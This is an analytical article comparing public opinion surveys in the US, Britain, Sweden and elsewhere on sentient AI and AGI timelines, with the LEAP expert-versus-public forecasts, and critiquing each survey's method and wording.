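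The 2021 figures below come from the institute's *Data publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*. The 2023 figures come from *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), a paper on the survey's first two waves, and the 2024 figures come from Pauketat and colleagues.

| Answer | Late 2021 | Spring 2023 | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could be sentient | 34.8% | 38.2% | 35% |
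| AI could never be sentient | 23.7% | 23.8% | 25% |
| Not sure whether it could | 41.5% | 38.0% | 40% |
| Some AI is already sentient | 18.1% | 18.8% | 17% |
| Average chance of sentient AI within 100 years | 60.0% | 64.1% | – |

The 2024 figures, and apparently the 2021 ones, are unweighted, so differences of a point or two mean little. Larger differences can also be due to chance. The 2021 sample needed substantial weighting to match the census, so its 1,232 interviews are about as informative as 942 from a sample that needed none. The equivalent number for 2023 is 1,109. With samples of that size, a share of around 35% has to change by about four points before chance is an unlikely explanation. The share who thought AI could be sentient rose by 3.4 points after ChatGPT and had fallen back to its old level by the end of 2024.

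The average estimate of the chance of AGI within 100 years rose by four percentage points. The rise was statistically significant, but we can infer almost nothing from it about what people expected in the next decade. Someone could raise their 100-year estimate from 60% to 64% without changing their estimate for any date they are likely to live to see.

People also rated existing AI slightly higher. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating of current AIs rose from 62.7 to 67.1 for thinking analytically and from 51.4 to 53.8 for being rational. Both changes were significant. In a separate survey later in 2023, respondents rated large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, at 57.7 for analytical thinking. So people seem to have been less impressed by chatbots than by whatever they pictured when they read "robots/AIs", a term the survey defined broadly enough to include virtual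 copies of human brains.

### Did the date for sentient AI move?

The published results conflict on the question about years, which should be the best evidence. The 2023 report by Pauketat and colleagues gives a median of ten years in 2021 and five in 2023. It describes this as a fall of three years, though its medians differ by five, and says the change was not statistically significant. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* reports a highly significant change, but its median excludes people who said AI was already sentient.

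The median can halve when only a few people change their answers, because people who are guessing tend to choose round numbers such as five, ten or 20. Suppose 48% of respondents say five years or less and the next large group says ten, so the median is ten. If another 3% switch to five, the median drops to five.

The team also changed how people entered their answers. In 2021, respondents typed 0 if they thought AI would never be sentient and −1 if they thought it already was. In 2023 the team swapped these codes, which is more natural because zero years from now means now. Anyone in 2021 who missed the instruction and typed 0 to mean "now" would have been recorded as answering "never". The researchers excluded "never" answers from the median, so these mistakes would have removed some of the earliest answers and made the median too late.

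The 2023 results show how large this effect could be. That year, 20% said AI was already sentient, 10% said it never would be, and the rest gave a number of years. Counting "already" as zero gives a median of five years, while excluding those people gives ten. If Americans had held the same views in 2021, and everyone who meant "already" had typed 0, the 2021 median would have been ten years and the change of codes alone would have produced the apparent fall to five. This is an extreme case, since most people presumably read the instructions, but it is enough to make the fall from ten to five unreliable.

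The data show some sign of this problem. The paper reports that the shares answering "already" and "never" to the question about years both changed significantly between the waves. But when the researchers asked directly whether any existing AI was sentient, the share saying yes hardly moved. If many more people had come to believe that sentient AI already existed, that share should have risen too.

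The answers from people who typed a positive number are better evidence, because neither code applied to them. Their median was ten years in 2023, and the paper reports a significant shift towards earlier dates since 2021. Some Americans probably did come to expect sentient AI sooner, but it is unclear how much sooner.

Many who gave dates also doubted that sentient AI would ever arrive. In 2023, 23.8% of respondents said AI could never be sentient, but only 10% answered "never" when asked for a number of years. So at least one in eight respondents said sentient AI was impossible and then gave a date for it or said it already existed. Another 38% were unsure whether it was possible, but the question about years had no "not sure" option. Pauketat and colleagues had noticed in 2021 that people sounded much less certain when they could choose "not sure", and they suspected that a long survey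 about sentient AI implied it was possible.

### Can AGI be built?

In *Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), the sociologist Jason Jones and the computer scientist Steven Skiena compare two samples of nearly 500 American adults each, one from March 2021 and one from April 2023. They asked about AGI itself, which they described as a computer system able to perform any intellectual task that a human can, whereas AIMS left the term undefined.

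Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) reports that Americans' agreement that AGI is possible rose significantly after ChatGPT's release. Opposition to giving AGI the same rights as a human being also grew. Americans weakly favored building AGI both before and after the release, with no significant change.

Jones and Skiena recruited their 2021 sample through Google Surveys, but Google closed it in late 2022, so they recruited the second sample through Prolific. In the 2024 comparison by Pauketat and colleagues, 41% of Prolific users thought sentient AI was possible, compared with 35% of the census-matched sample. A change of platform could therefore produce a rise of several points even if nobody had changed their mind.

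That comparison is only a rough guide, because it concerns sentience and the census-matched sample did not come from Google Surveys. Prolific users also weren't more credulous on every question, since only 11% of them thought sentient AI already existed, compared with 17% of the other sample. But the platform effect on belief that advanced AI is possible matches the direction of the change Jones and Skiena found, so their result is weak evidence that ChatGPT changed minds. They planned to repeat the survey in spring 2024 with the 2023 method, which would give a cleaner comparison, but only between two dates after ChatGPT.

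People can also believe that AGI is possible without expecting it soon. For example, someone could have become certain in 2023 that AGI can be built and still have expected it in 2100.

### The short dates of 2023

In the AIMS supplement of May to July 2023, Pauketat and colleagues asked when the first AGI, the first human-level AI and the first superintelligence would arrive. Excluding people who answered "never", the median answers were two years for AGI and five years for each of the other two.

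The Sentience Institute suggests that the median American expects AI to become general first, and to reach human-level and superhuman intelligence soon afterwards. Most respondents probably had no such sequence in mind. They received no definitions, and the order is strange because AGI, as usually defined, would already be close to human level. The median estimate was five years for human-level AI, superintelligence and, in the main 2023 survey, sentient AI. These milestones are very different, so many people may have been using the same round number to mean "fairly soon".

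The shorter estimate for AGI may come from people who took "general" to mean a chatbot that can discuss anything. In December 2023, Metaculus users expected the first "weakly general" AI in March 2026 and a more demanding kind of AGI in August 2032. The Sentience Institute points out that the March 2026 date is very close to the public's date for AGI. If people had something like the weaker system in mind, they may not have disagreed with the forecasters.

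Earlier questions in the supplement could also have made advanced AI seem close. Before giving any dates, respondents answered questions about the risks of AI, such as whether it was likely to cause human extinction and whether they supported a ban on AGI "that is smarter than humans". They also said which AI companies and systems they had heard of, from a list that included OpenAI and GPT-4. Someone who has just considered banning a technology may well assume that it is coming. Without those questions, respondents might have given later dates, though nobody appears to have tested this.

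Public First, a British research company, also got early dates. Its American respondents on average expected "human level artificial general intelligence" between 2023 and 2029, a range that includes both AIMS dates, 2025 for AGI and 2028 for human-level AI. The range looks like one of the periods that respondents could choose from. If so, the average person might have expected AGI within months or in six years. Public First's result makes it less likely that the early AIMS dates came only from one unusual questionnaire, but it does little to narrow down the exact year.

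Public First polled Americans again in 2024, but both polls came after ChatGPT's release, so even a direct comparison could not show how the release affected expectations.

In February 2026, Pauketat and colleagues wrote that the US public expects sentient AI, human-like AI, general intelligence and superintelligence "within 2–5 years". This range matches the 2023 medians, so it appears to mean 2025 to 2028, not the 2028 to 2031 that a reader in 2026 might assume. Pauketat (2026) reports in *2025 End of Year Summary* that the institute ran another wave of AIMS and another supplement in 2025, but the summary gives no new dates for AGI.

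### More worry, and some surprise

Americans' worries about AI grew more clearly than their expectations of it. Between late 2021 and spring 2023, the share of AIMS respondents who agreed that AI may harm them personally rose from 50.7% to 58.7%. The share who thought it may harm people in the US rose from 64.5% to 70.4%, and the share who thought it may harm future generations rose from 69.2% to 74.7%. All three changes were statistically significant, but in their 2023 report, Pauketat and colleagues found significant changes in only nine of the 93 items and combined scores they compared.

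The survey doesn't show that people became more worried because they thought advanced AI was closer. Someone can worry about current AI, for example that a chatbot will take their job or spread lies, without having any view about AGI. In the 2023 supplement, 48.9% of respondents said AI development was too fast, 30.0% said its pace was fine, and 2.5% said it was too slow. These are opinions about how fast AI should develop, and a person could think it is developing too fast while still believing that human-level AI is 50 years away.

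The attention ChatGPT received also didn't make Americans feel much better informed. In a poll published by the Stevens Institute of Technology, Morning Consult (2023) found that 47% of US adults had heard of AI and knew a little about it, the same share as in 2021, while 12% had never heard of it, up one point. AIMS respondents reported seeing more stories and news about AI in 2023 than in 2021, so people seem to have come across the subject more often without feeling they understood it better. That would help explain why their long-term expectations moved so little.

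AI researchers changed their forecasts much more. Between summer 2022 and autumn 2023, their 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years closer. No survey asked the American public for the date of HLMI in both of those years, so the two groups can't be compared directly. But the public may not have been able to shorten its forecast by as much, because in 2018 it already expected HLMI within about eight years.

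More recent evidence is indirect. Quinnipiac University (2026) reported in March that a slight majority of US adults thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. Taken alone, this suggests that many people would now give earlier dates for AGI than they used to. The result doesn't show how much earlier, or whether they ever had a date in mind. They could also have been surprised by how quickly AI spread through schools and offices rather than by what it can do. In the same poll, 51% said they had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about.

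The Quinnipiac result is also hard to reconcile with the early dates people gave in 2023. People who seriously expected AGI by 2025 and superintelligence by 2028 should not have found the AI of early 2026 surprisingly advanced. Some may have forgotten what they expected, and the two pollsters questioned different people. But if a majority really was surprised, many of the two-year and five-year answers were probably quick guesses held with little conviction.

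## What do people in Britain and other countries expect?

In 2024, the last time a pollster asked, about half of British adults expected an AI as smart as a human by the end of the 2030s. In Sweden that year, more than seven in ten people said AI would never do all types of jobs as well as humans. Being as smart as a human and doing every type of job as well as humans are very different standards, so these results don't show that Swedes are much more sceptical than Britons. Pollsters in other countries mostly ask how AI will affect people's lives, so there is little evidence of when people there expect AGI.

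### Britain in 2023 and 2024

Public First surveyed 2,003 British adults online between 8 and 14 March 2023 and weighted their answers by age, gender, region and social grade. It asked them to choose the decade in which the first AI as smart as a human, "either a computer program or a robot", was likely to appear. The median answer was 2030–2039, and 21% said such an AI already existed. Americans surveyed by Public First in 2023 gave an earlier average date, but Public First (2025) found that only just over 21% of Americans expected AGI before the end of the decade.

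Public First repeated the British poll in the first half of 2024. This time 47% expected an AI as smart as a human by the end of the 2030s, compared with 49% a year earlier, and 20% said one already existed. Public First describes the 2024 sample as nationally representative but doesn't give its size. If it was about as large as the 2023 sample, the two-point difference is well within sampling error.

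The 47% presumably includes the people who said it had already happened, which would leave 27% who expected it between 2024 and 2039. The totals for both years are slightly below half, so the median would be later than 2039 if all respondents were included. Public First's median of 2030–2039 therefore probably excludes people who said they didn't know.

The date stayed the same even though the share of Britons who said AI was developing faster than they had expected rose from 38% to 54% between the two polls. OpenAI released GPT-4 on the last day of the first poll, so much better chatbots had been available for a year by the time of the second.

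One possible explanation is that people answered in decades, so someone whose guess moved from 2038 to 2031 would have given the same answer both times. People may also have been surprised by how quickly chatbots spread, without concluding that human-level AI was any closer. Or they may never have connected the two questions, as seems likely for many of the Americans who gave very early dates in 2023 and were then surprised by AI's progress.

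AI researchers' forecasts moved closer to the British public's between Public First's first and second polls. At the time of the first poll, the latest ESPAI result was from 2022 and put HLMI at 2060, at least two decades after the British median. By the second poll, the researchers' date was 2047. The public's answer was closer to that of Metaculus users, whose median in spring 2023 was October 2031, and Public First noted in 2024 that the public roughly agreed with prediction markets. But "as smart as a human" is a much vaguer standard than the ones researchers and Metaculus users were asked about, so some of the agreement could be accidental.

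In 2024 Public First also asked when an AI would be at least ten times as intelligent as a human. Its summary gives the share who expected this by the end of the 2040s as 39%, but its main text puts it at "around half" and doesn't explain the difference. It is hard to know what respondents pictured, since there is no accepted scale for measuring whether one mind is ten times as intelligent as another.

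### The fifth who say it has already happened

One in five Britons think AI is already as smart as a human, but ChatGPT may not be the reason, because YouGov found almost the same share before ChatGPT existed. The earlier poll was about robots overtaking human intelligence, which is, if anything, a higher standard than matching it. In that poll, 21% said robots had already done so, 38% said they would in time and 20% said they never would.

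Some of these respondents may have been thinking of machines much simpler than chatbots. When YouGov showed people a list of technologies, 61% counted things like driverless cars and automatic vacuum cleaners as robots, and 22% counted self-checkouts and cash machines. Anyone who judges intelligence by speed at arithmetic could reasonably say that machines overtook us decades ago. In 2024, Public First found that many people thought current AI models were good at maths and had perfect memories but were weak at common sense and at sounding sympathetic.

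Public First also asked which abilities an AI would need before people would call it as smart as a human. The most common answers in 2023 were:

| Requirement | Share of British adults |
|---|---|
| Feel emotions | 49% |
| Hold a conversation with a human | 46% |
| Be creative | 44% |
| Discover a new scientific idea | 37% |

Respondents could choose more than one. Only 13% said an AI could never be as smart as a human.

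The answers make the British median hard to interpret. ChatGPT could already hold a conversation in March 2023, so people who required only that had good reason to answer "already". Those who required emotions were estimating when a very different machine would arrive, and only 5% of respondents thought the most advanced AIs could feel pain. None of the expert surveys' definitions requires feelings, so half of the British public might accept that AI had met every definition and still say that it was not as smart as a human.

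Statista, which republishes other organisations' data, reports a 2018 survey that asked Britons when AI would be smart enough to replace humans in many roles. 27% said within their lifetime, and 44% said eventually, but not in their lifetime. These answers seem to put advanced AI decades later than Public First's results do, but the gap may partly reflect the wording of the questions. In YouGov's poll, which was also taken before ChatGPT but asked a different question, a fifth of Britons said machines had already overtaken them. The 2018 answers also can't be converted into a date, because "in my lifetime" means something different to a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old.

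YouGov still asks about robots' intelligence twice a year in its tracker *How intelligent Brits think robots are*, which surveys about 2,000 adults each time. According to TruePublica's *How intelligent do Brits think robots are* (2023), half the public said in October 2023 that robots would become more intelligent than humans in the future, and 19% said they would not. That half is more than the 38% in the older poll, but TruePublica's brief report doesn't mention anyone who thought it had already happened, so the two figures can't safely be compared. Like the older poll, the tracker covers whether machines will overtake people but not when.

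### British polls since 2024

No British poll from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked when human-level AI will arrive, though polls have asked other questions about AI. When YouGov described AGI to 2,082 British adults in December 2023, 43% said it would make society worse. Verian's *Polling Methodological Note* (2026) describes a survey of 1,427 adults from a panel recruited at randomly chosen addresses. In that survey, 72% were concerned about AI replacing human judgement in critical decisions. Someone could share that concern while thinking AI is far below human level, and might be more concerned for that reason.

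The closest recent survey question has a deadline but is about jobs. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that nearly six in ten people agreed with a 2025 prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The polling company Opinium conducted the survey in the second half of April 2026, according to the college's *AI and the future of work* (2026).

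Agreeing with someone else's forecast is easier than making one. Respondents were given a well-known executive's prediction that AI "could" eliminate the jobs, so someone who thought this possible but unlikely might still have agreed. Entry-level office work is also a small part of the work people do. Software that drafts letters and checks invoices could replace many junior staff long before any machine matches a senior doctor or engineer. The King's poll is good evidence that Britons expect disruption soon, but the most recent British evidence about human-level AI is Public First's poll from early 2024.

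### What the Swedish figures show

The Swedish survey has a better sample than most polls on this subject. Fors Connolly and colleagues invited a random sample to answer online from 24 June 2024, then posted a paper version to those who hadn't replied. Offering a paper version helps reach people who rarely use the internet. By 21 October they had 1,026 completed surveys, a response rate of 25.4%.

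Respondents answered yes or no to whether they expected each of six possible effects of AI, and those who said yes chose the period in which they expected it. The table groups the periods and counts everyone who gave a usable answer to each question. The last column gives the median among only those who said yes.

| Development | Within 10 years | 11–20 years | More than 20 years | Never | Median if expected |
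|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very significant medical advances | 57.3% | 21.2% | 4.1% | 17.4% | 6–10 years |
| Very large rise in unemployment | 27.8% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 59.1% | 6–10 years |
| Very large deterioration of democracy | 27.8% | 9.5% | 1.4% | 61.3% | 6–10 years |
| Very large improvement in living standards | 20.2% | 16.4% | 3.7% | 59.7% | About 10 years |
| Superintelligent machines that humans can't control | 9.5% | 13.7% | 10.8% | 66.1% | About 15 years |
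| Machines that do all types of jobs as well as humans | 13.1% | 9.8% | 5.4% | 71.6% | 11–15 years |

In a survey of Swedes by Fors Connolly and colleagues, only 5.4% of respondents chose more than 20 years as the time until AGI, fewer than one in five of those who expected it at all. The researchers write in their abstract that Swedes projected AGI "beyond 20 years", which is right only if "never" counts as more than 20 years away. Together, those two answers account for 77% of respondents.

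In the table, 13.1% expected such machines within ten years. The paper's discussion section gives 12%, perhaps because it leaves out the people who said less than one year. Among everyone who expected such machines at all, the median is early in the 11-to-15-year period, at around 2035. That median comes from only about 265 people, so sampling error alone could put it anywhere from just under ten years to about 13, or roughly 2034 to 2037. Even so, the Swedes who expected machines to match humans at every job gave a date in the same decade as the British median.

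### Why so many Swedes said never

British and Swedish answers differ much more in how many people said "never". In Public First's 2023 poll, 13% of Britons said an AI could never be as smart as a human. Among Swedes, 71.6% said AI would never do all types of jobs as well as humans.

One result in the Swedish survey suggests that this has more to do with jobs than with intelligence. More Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence (33.9%) than machines that could do every job (28.4%), so at least one in 20 must have expected machines that were far more intelligent than people but still couldn't do every job. That view is coherent if they were thinking of jobs such as nursing, in which skilled hands or human company matter. But then their "never" wasn't a judgement about how intelligent AI could become.

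The Swedish survey asked about all types of jobs, so anyone who doubted that machines could do even one of them had to give the sceptical answer. In Public First's 2024 poll, Britons thought AI might take over computer programming, routine manufacturing and customer service within 20 years, but were much less convinced about doctors, actors, musicians and scientists. People are more willing to believe that AI could do one particular job, even their own. In 2023, 40% of British workers thought that within a decade an AI could do their job better than them, while only 13.1% of Swedes expected machines to do all jobs as well as humans in a similar period.

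Fors Connolly and colleagues suspect that their wording encouraged scepticism. They point out that researchers in the 2023 ESPAI also gave a much later date, 2116, when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks. The choice between "will" and "will not" probably added to the scepticism.

Some of the difference may still be national, but no poll seems to have asked Swedes and Britons the same question with a specific date, so the size of any national difference is unknown. Unfamiliarity with technology is unlikely to explain Swedish doubt, because Fors Connolly and colleagues chose Sweden partly because Swedes are among the first in Europe to adopt new technologies.

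### Age, education and knowledge

In Sweden, people who knew more about AI gave almost the same dates as people who knew less. Fors Connolly and colleagues calculated correlations between respondents' characteristics and the periods they chose. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rise and fall together, −1 that they always move in opposite directions, and 0 that they are unrelated.

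| Characteristic | Date for machines that do all jobs | Date for uncontrollable superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Age | −0.12 | −0.19 |
| Self-rated knowledge of AI | 0.02 | 0.14 |

None of the correlations for machines that do all jobs is statistically significant. For superintelligence, two correlations are significant but weak. Older people expected it sooner, and people who said they knew more about AI expected it later. The stronger correlation, with age, accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the answers. The researchers had predicted that more educated people would give earlier dates, but they found no sign of this.

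The dates people gave were much more closely related to each other. People who expected machines to do all jobs early also tended to expect superintelligence early (a correlation of 0.70) and a very large rise in unemployment early (0.41). A person's general sense of how fast AI will change things therefore predicted their date better than their schooling or what they thought they knew. Similarly, in 2017, those of Walsh's readers who expected HLMI early also thought more occupations were at risk.

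These correlations cover only people who expected the development, so they can't show who was most likely to say "never". Age may matter more for that answer. In YouGov's earlier British poll, 26% of people over 55 said robots would never reach human intelligence, compared with 12% of those aged 18 to 24. If Swedes are similar, many older sceptics gave no date, and the older people who did give one may have been unusually impressed by AI, which would help explain why they expected superintelligence sooner.

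*AI väntas förvärra nästan allt* ("AI is expected to make almost everything worse", 2026) reports a survey by Futurion, a Swedish think tank, which asked 2,013 people online in March 2026 how AI would change various social problems within five years. The share who expected AI to make unemployment worse was about 30 percentage points larger than the share who expected an improvement. In the 2024 survey, only 9% expected AI to cause a very large rise in unemployment within five years. The 2026 question counted even a slight worsening, so the difference between the results doesn't show whether Swedes now expect human-level machines any sooner.

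### Germany, France and international surveys

No pollster appears to have asked a representative sample of Germans or French people when they expect AGI. The closest German question comes from the digital industry association Bitkom, which asks when AI will noticeably change society, for better or worse. Bitkom asked 1,004 people by telephone in autumn 2023, and its *Künstliche Intelligenz 2026* (2026) reports a later survey of 1,003 people under the heading "AI is changing society – now!" Germans can agree with that heading because chatbots have changed homework and customer service, and still think that no machine will ever match a human being.

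The French report *Vivre avec l'intelligence artificielle* (Ipsos, 2025) found that half of the 11,000 adults surveyed in 11 countries in late 2024 were afraid of AI. That doesn't show when they expect AGI, since they may fear fraud or surveillance using AI that already exists.

In another Ipsos survey, cited in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), more than 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore said they expect AI to profoundly change their lives in the next three to five years. The stated period makes this result easier to mistake for an AGI forecast, but a technology can profoundly change people's lives without being able to do their jobs, as smartphones did.

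Questions about losing one's own job have the same weakness. Dreksler and colleagues report that most people in North America and Europe don't expect AI to replace them at work in the next few years. Some of them may think that AI will soon be able to do their job but that their employer will be slow to use it.

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) is one of the largest international surveys, but its answers can't be turned into expected dates for AGI. Its questions include whether people trust their own country, the EU, the US and China to regulate AI. The survey covers 25 countries, including Japan and India, with 28,333 respondents outside the US. Pew interviewed people by telephone or face to face, so it could reach some who would never join an online panel. Surveys this large would be a good place to ask for a date, because they put the same questions to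 people in many countries.

Some Australians have given dates, though not in a representative poll. More than a third of the readers who volunteered for Walsh's 2017 survey lived in Australia, but the median of 2039 combines answers from all countries. Minderoo Foundation's *AI attitudes report* (2026) covers a broader sample of 2,010 Australian adults, surveyed in January 2026. Of these, 46% thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits and 33% thought the opposite, but these answers don't show when they expect AGI.

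## When both groups answer the same questions, who expects faster progress?

In the largest comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP surveys, experts have usually expected faster AI progress than the public has. The surveys have put the same questions to experts, superforecasters and members of the American public since June 2025. Two other recent studies that questioned both groups found smaller differences, and in one the public gave rapid progress a higher chance than any expert group did. In 2017, Walsh's readers gave much earlier dates than experts did, but those readers were not a representative sample.

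### Who is on the panel

Murphy and colleagues chose experts whom policymakers would likely consult. The 339 who completed the early surveys included 119 people working on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. About a quarter of the industry group worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Around 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also joined the panel.

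Most people in the public group had been especially engaged participants in earlier research. The institute weights their answers to represent the US population, but they are probably still more careful than typical poll respondents and more comfortable with percentages.

Some members of the public may still have answered carelessly or misunderstood the questions. To test whether this explained their slower forecasts, Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had forecast poorly. Neither group systematically expected more progress than the other, so careless answers are unlikely to be the main reason for the gap.

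### The gap in 2025

In the first three surveys, the public's median forecast implied less progress than the experts' in 71% of comparisons and more progress in 21%. In the remaining 9%, the two were statistically indistinguishable. The table shows some of the larger differences, with medians in the first three rows and average probabilities in the last two.

| Forecast | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
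| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| Share of US ride-hailing trips made by autonomous vehicles in 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs in 2040 | 25% | 15% |
| Chance that by 2040 AI matters at least as much as electricity | 63% | 43% |
| Chance that by 2040 AI matters at least as much as the printing press | 32% | 22% |

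The public still expected a lot of change. Autonomous vehicles made 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024, so a 12% share would be more than 40 times as large. The slower forecasts weren't necessarily more realistic. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that the public and superforecasters had underestimated recent progress by more than AI experts had.

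Several of these questions are about how widely people will use AI, which depends on employers, regulators and customers as well as on the technology. Someone could expect AGI in 2035 and still think most offices will be slow to adopt it. But the public also gave lower forecasts for what AI would be able to do. For example, the median member of the public expected AI to score 50% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while the median expert expected 75%.

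The groups' views overlap a great deal. Murphy and colleagues calculate that a randomly chosen expert is 16% more likely than chance to predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public. If chance means 50%, the expert gives the faster forecast in about 58 of 100 such pairs, or 66 if the 16% means percentage points.

Among the experts, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts. Superforecasters expected only slightly less progress than the experts did. Most superforecasters have no obvious stake in AI, so experts' enthusiasm for their own field can't fully explain why they expected faster progress.

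### When the panel expects AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI in its eighth survey, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050, and 75% by 2065.

Multiplying each of these conditional probabilities by 80% gives a rough overall forecast:

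| Year | Chance by then, if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The experts' overall chance reaches 50% when their conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. A conditional chance of 62.5% is halfway between the 2050 and 2065 figures, so if it rises steadily between those years, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057 or 2058.

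This calculation is only approximate because the median answer to one question and the median answer to another can come from different people. Suppose three experts give these answers:

| Expert | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |

The medians of the first two columns are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median of the experts' own overall chances is 28.5%. The institute could avoid this discrepancy by combining each panelist's answers before taking the median.

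The superforecasters also gave AGI an 80% chance. Assuming it arrives, their median date was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts'. If their uncertainty is similar to the experts', the date by which they would give AGI a 50% chance overall is around 2055.

It is also unclear exactly which definition of AGI the panelists read. The institute's main description requires AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile and limits its cost. A footnote in the same article sets a higher performance standard, beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and doesn't mention cost. The main description is much more detailed, so it is probably closer to what panelists read.

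The experts' unconditional date is about ten years later than the 2047 date for HLMI in the 2023 ESPAI. This is surprising because their definition is easier to meet, since HLMI also has to do physical work. The two surveys had different respondents and methods, so the gap can't be attributed to experts changing their minds since 2023.

The institute's article on the survey doesn't report when the public expects AGI. The closest published comparison is a question about how long a task AI can complete.

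### When AI will complete a day's work

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. A model with a time horizon of eight hours at 80% success would complete four out of five software tasks that take a human expert eight hours.

The median expert gave a 50% chance that a model would reach this level by 2030, seven years earlier than the median member of the public, who said 2037. The median superforecaster said 2028. An eight-hour software task is a much lower bar than AGI, so the public's date for AGI would presumably be later than 2037 if its forecasts are consistent.

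The groups agreed much more closely about the near future. When the survey began, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

Combining these forecasts with the dates for an eight-hour horizon shows how quickly each group expected progress to slow down. Going from a horizon of h hours to eight hours takes log₂(8/h) doublings.

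| Group | Doublings expected from April to December 2026 | Further doublings needed to reach eight hours | Time allowed for those further doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1.2 | 1.2 | About 3 to 4 years |
| Superforecasters | 1.2 | 1.2 | About 1 to 2 years |
| Public | 1.0 | 1.4 | About 10 to 11 years |

All three groups expected progress to slow after 2026, but the public expected a far sharper slowdown, from one doubling in eight months to one in more than seven years. Some may have expected an obstacle, such as a shortage of computing power. Others may have chosen a date that sounded reasonable without working out what continued doubling would imply. As with the AGI forecast, the calculation combines medians from separate questions, so few people may have expected exactly this path.

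### Expected impact since 2025

The institute also asked in summer 2025 and spring 2026 how much AI will have changed society by 2040. It used the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

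Panelists gave a probability for each level. Multiplying each level by its probability and adding the results gives a person's expected level. The averages were:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The public's average answer hardly changed, so its gap with the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81 levels, and its gap with the superforecasters doubled from 0.32 to 0.64. The size of these changes is hard to interpret because averaging treats the step from credit cards to electricity as equal to the step from electricity to agriculture. The direction is clearer, since among experts who answered both times, the share who thought a technology of the century was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

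About three-quarters of panelists gave forecasts within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

Dislike of AI may not explain why the public gives it lower ratings, because the public also gives lower odds of an AI disaster. Only 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive overall impact on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. In the survey that followed, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 35% among the public, 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters.

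The public's estimate for disaster was no higher than the experts', so dislike of AI probably doesn't explain its forecasts. It seems more likely that the public expects AI to be less powerful than the experts do, or gives lower probabilities to dramatic events of any kind.

### The dispute over the scenario question

One of LEAP's most quoted results came from a question that many panelists may have misunderstood. In the first survey, the institute described three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030:

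- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant. It can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate progress:** AI is an effective collaborator. It can handle almost all freelance programming jobs that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can write prize-winning books and compress years of research into months or days.

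The institute asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030. The average answer was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. In the first version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues reported these figures as the chances experts gave each scenario of being the closest match.

The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separates three questions that are easy to confuse:

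1. How likely is rapid progress?
2. How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
3. What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The answers can differ even if a panelist reasons perfectly. In titotal's example, a panelist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, they see a 90% chance that the panel will recognise it, and if it doesn't, a 20% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" anyway. Their answer to the second question should be:

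0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36, or 36%

This is 13 points higher than the panelist's own estimate of the chance of rapid progress.

The third question, the one the institute asked, is about the share of the panel that will choose "rapid", not a probability. People with very different expectations can give the same answer to it. Someone who is sure that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 30%. If the institute scores answers by their squared error, as titotal reports, so should someone who sees a 30% chance that everyone will choose it and a 70% chance that nobody will.

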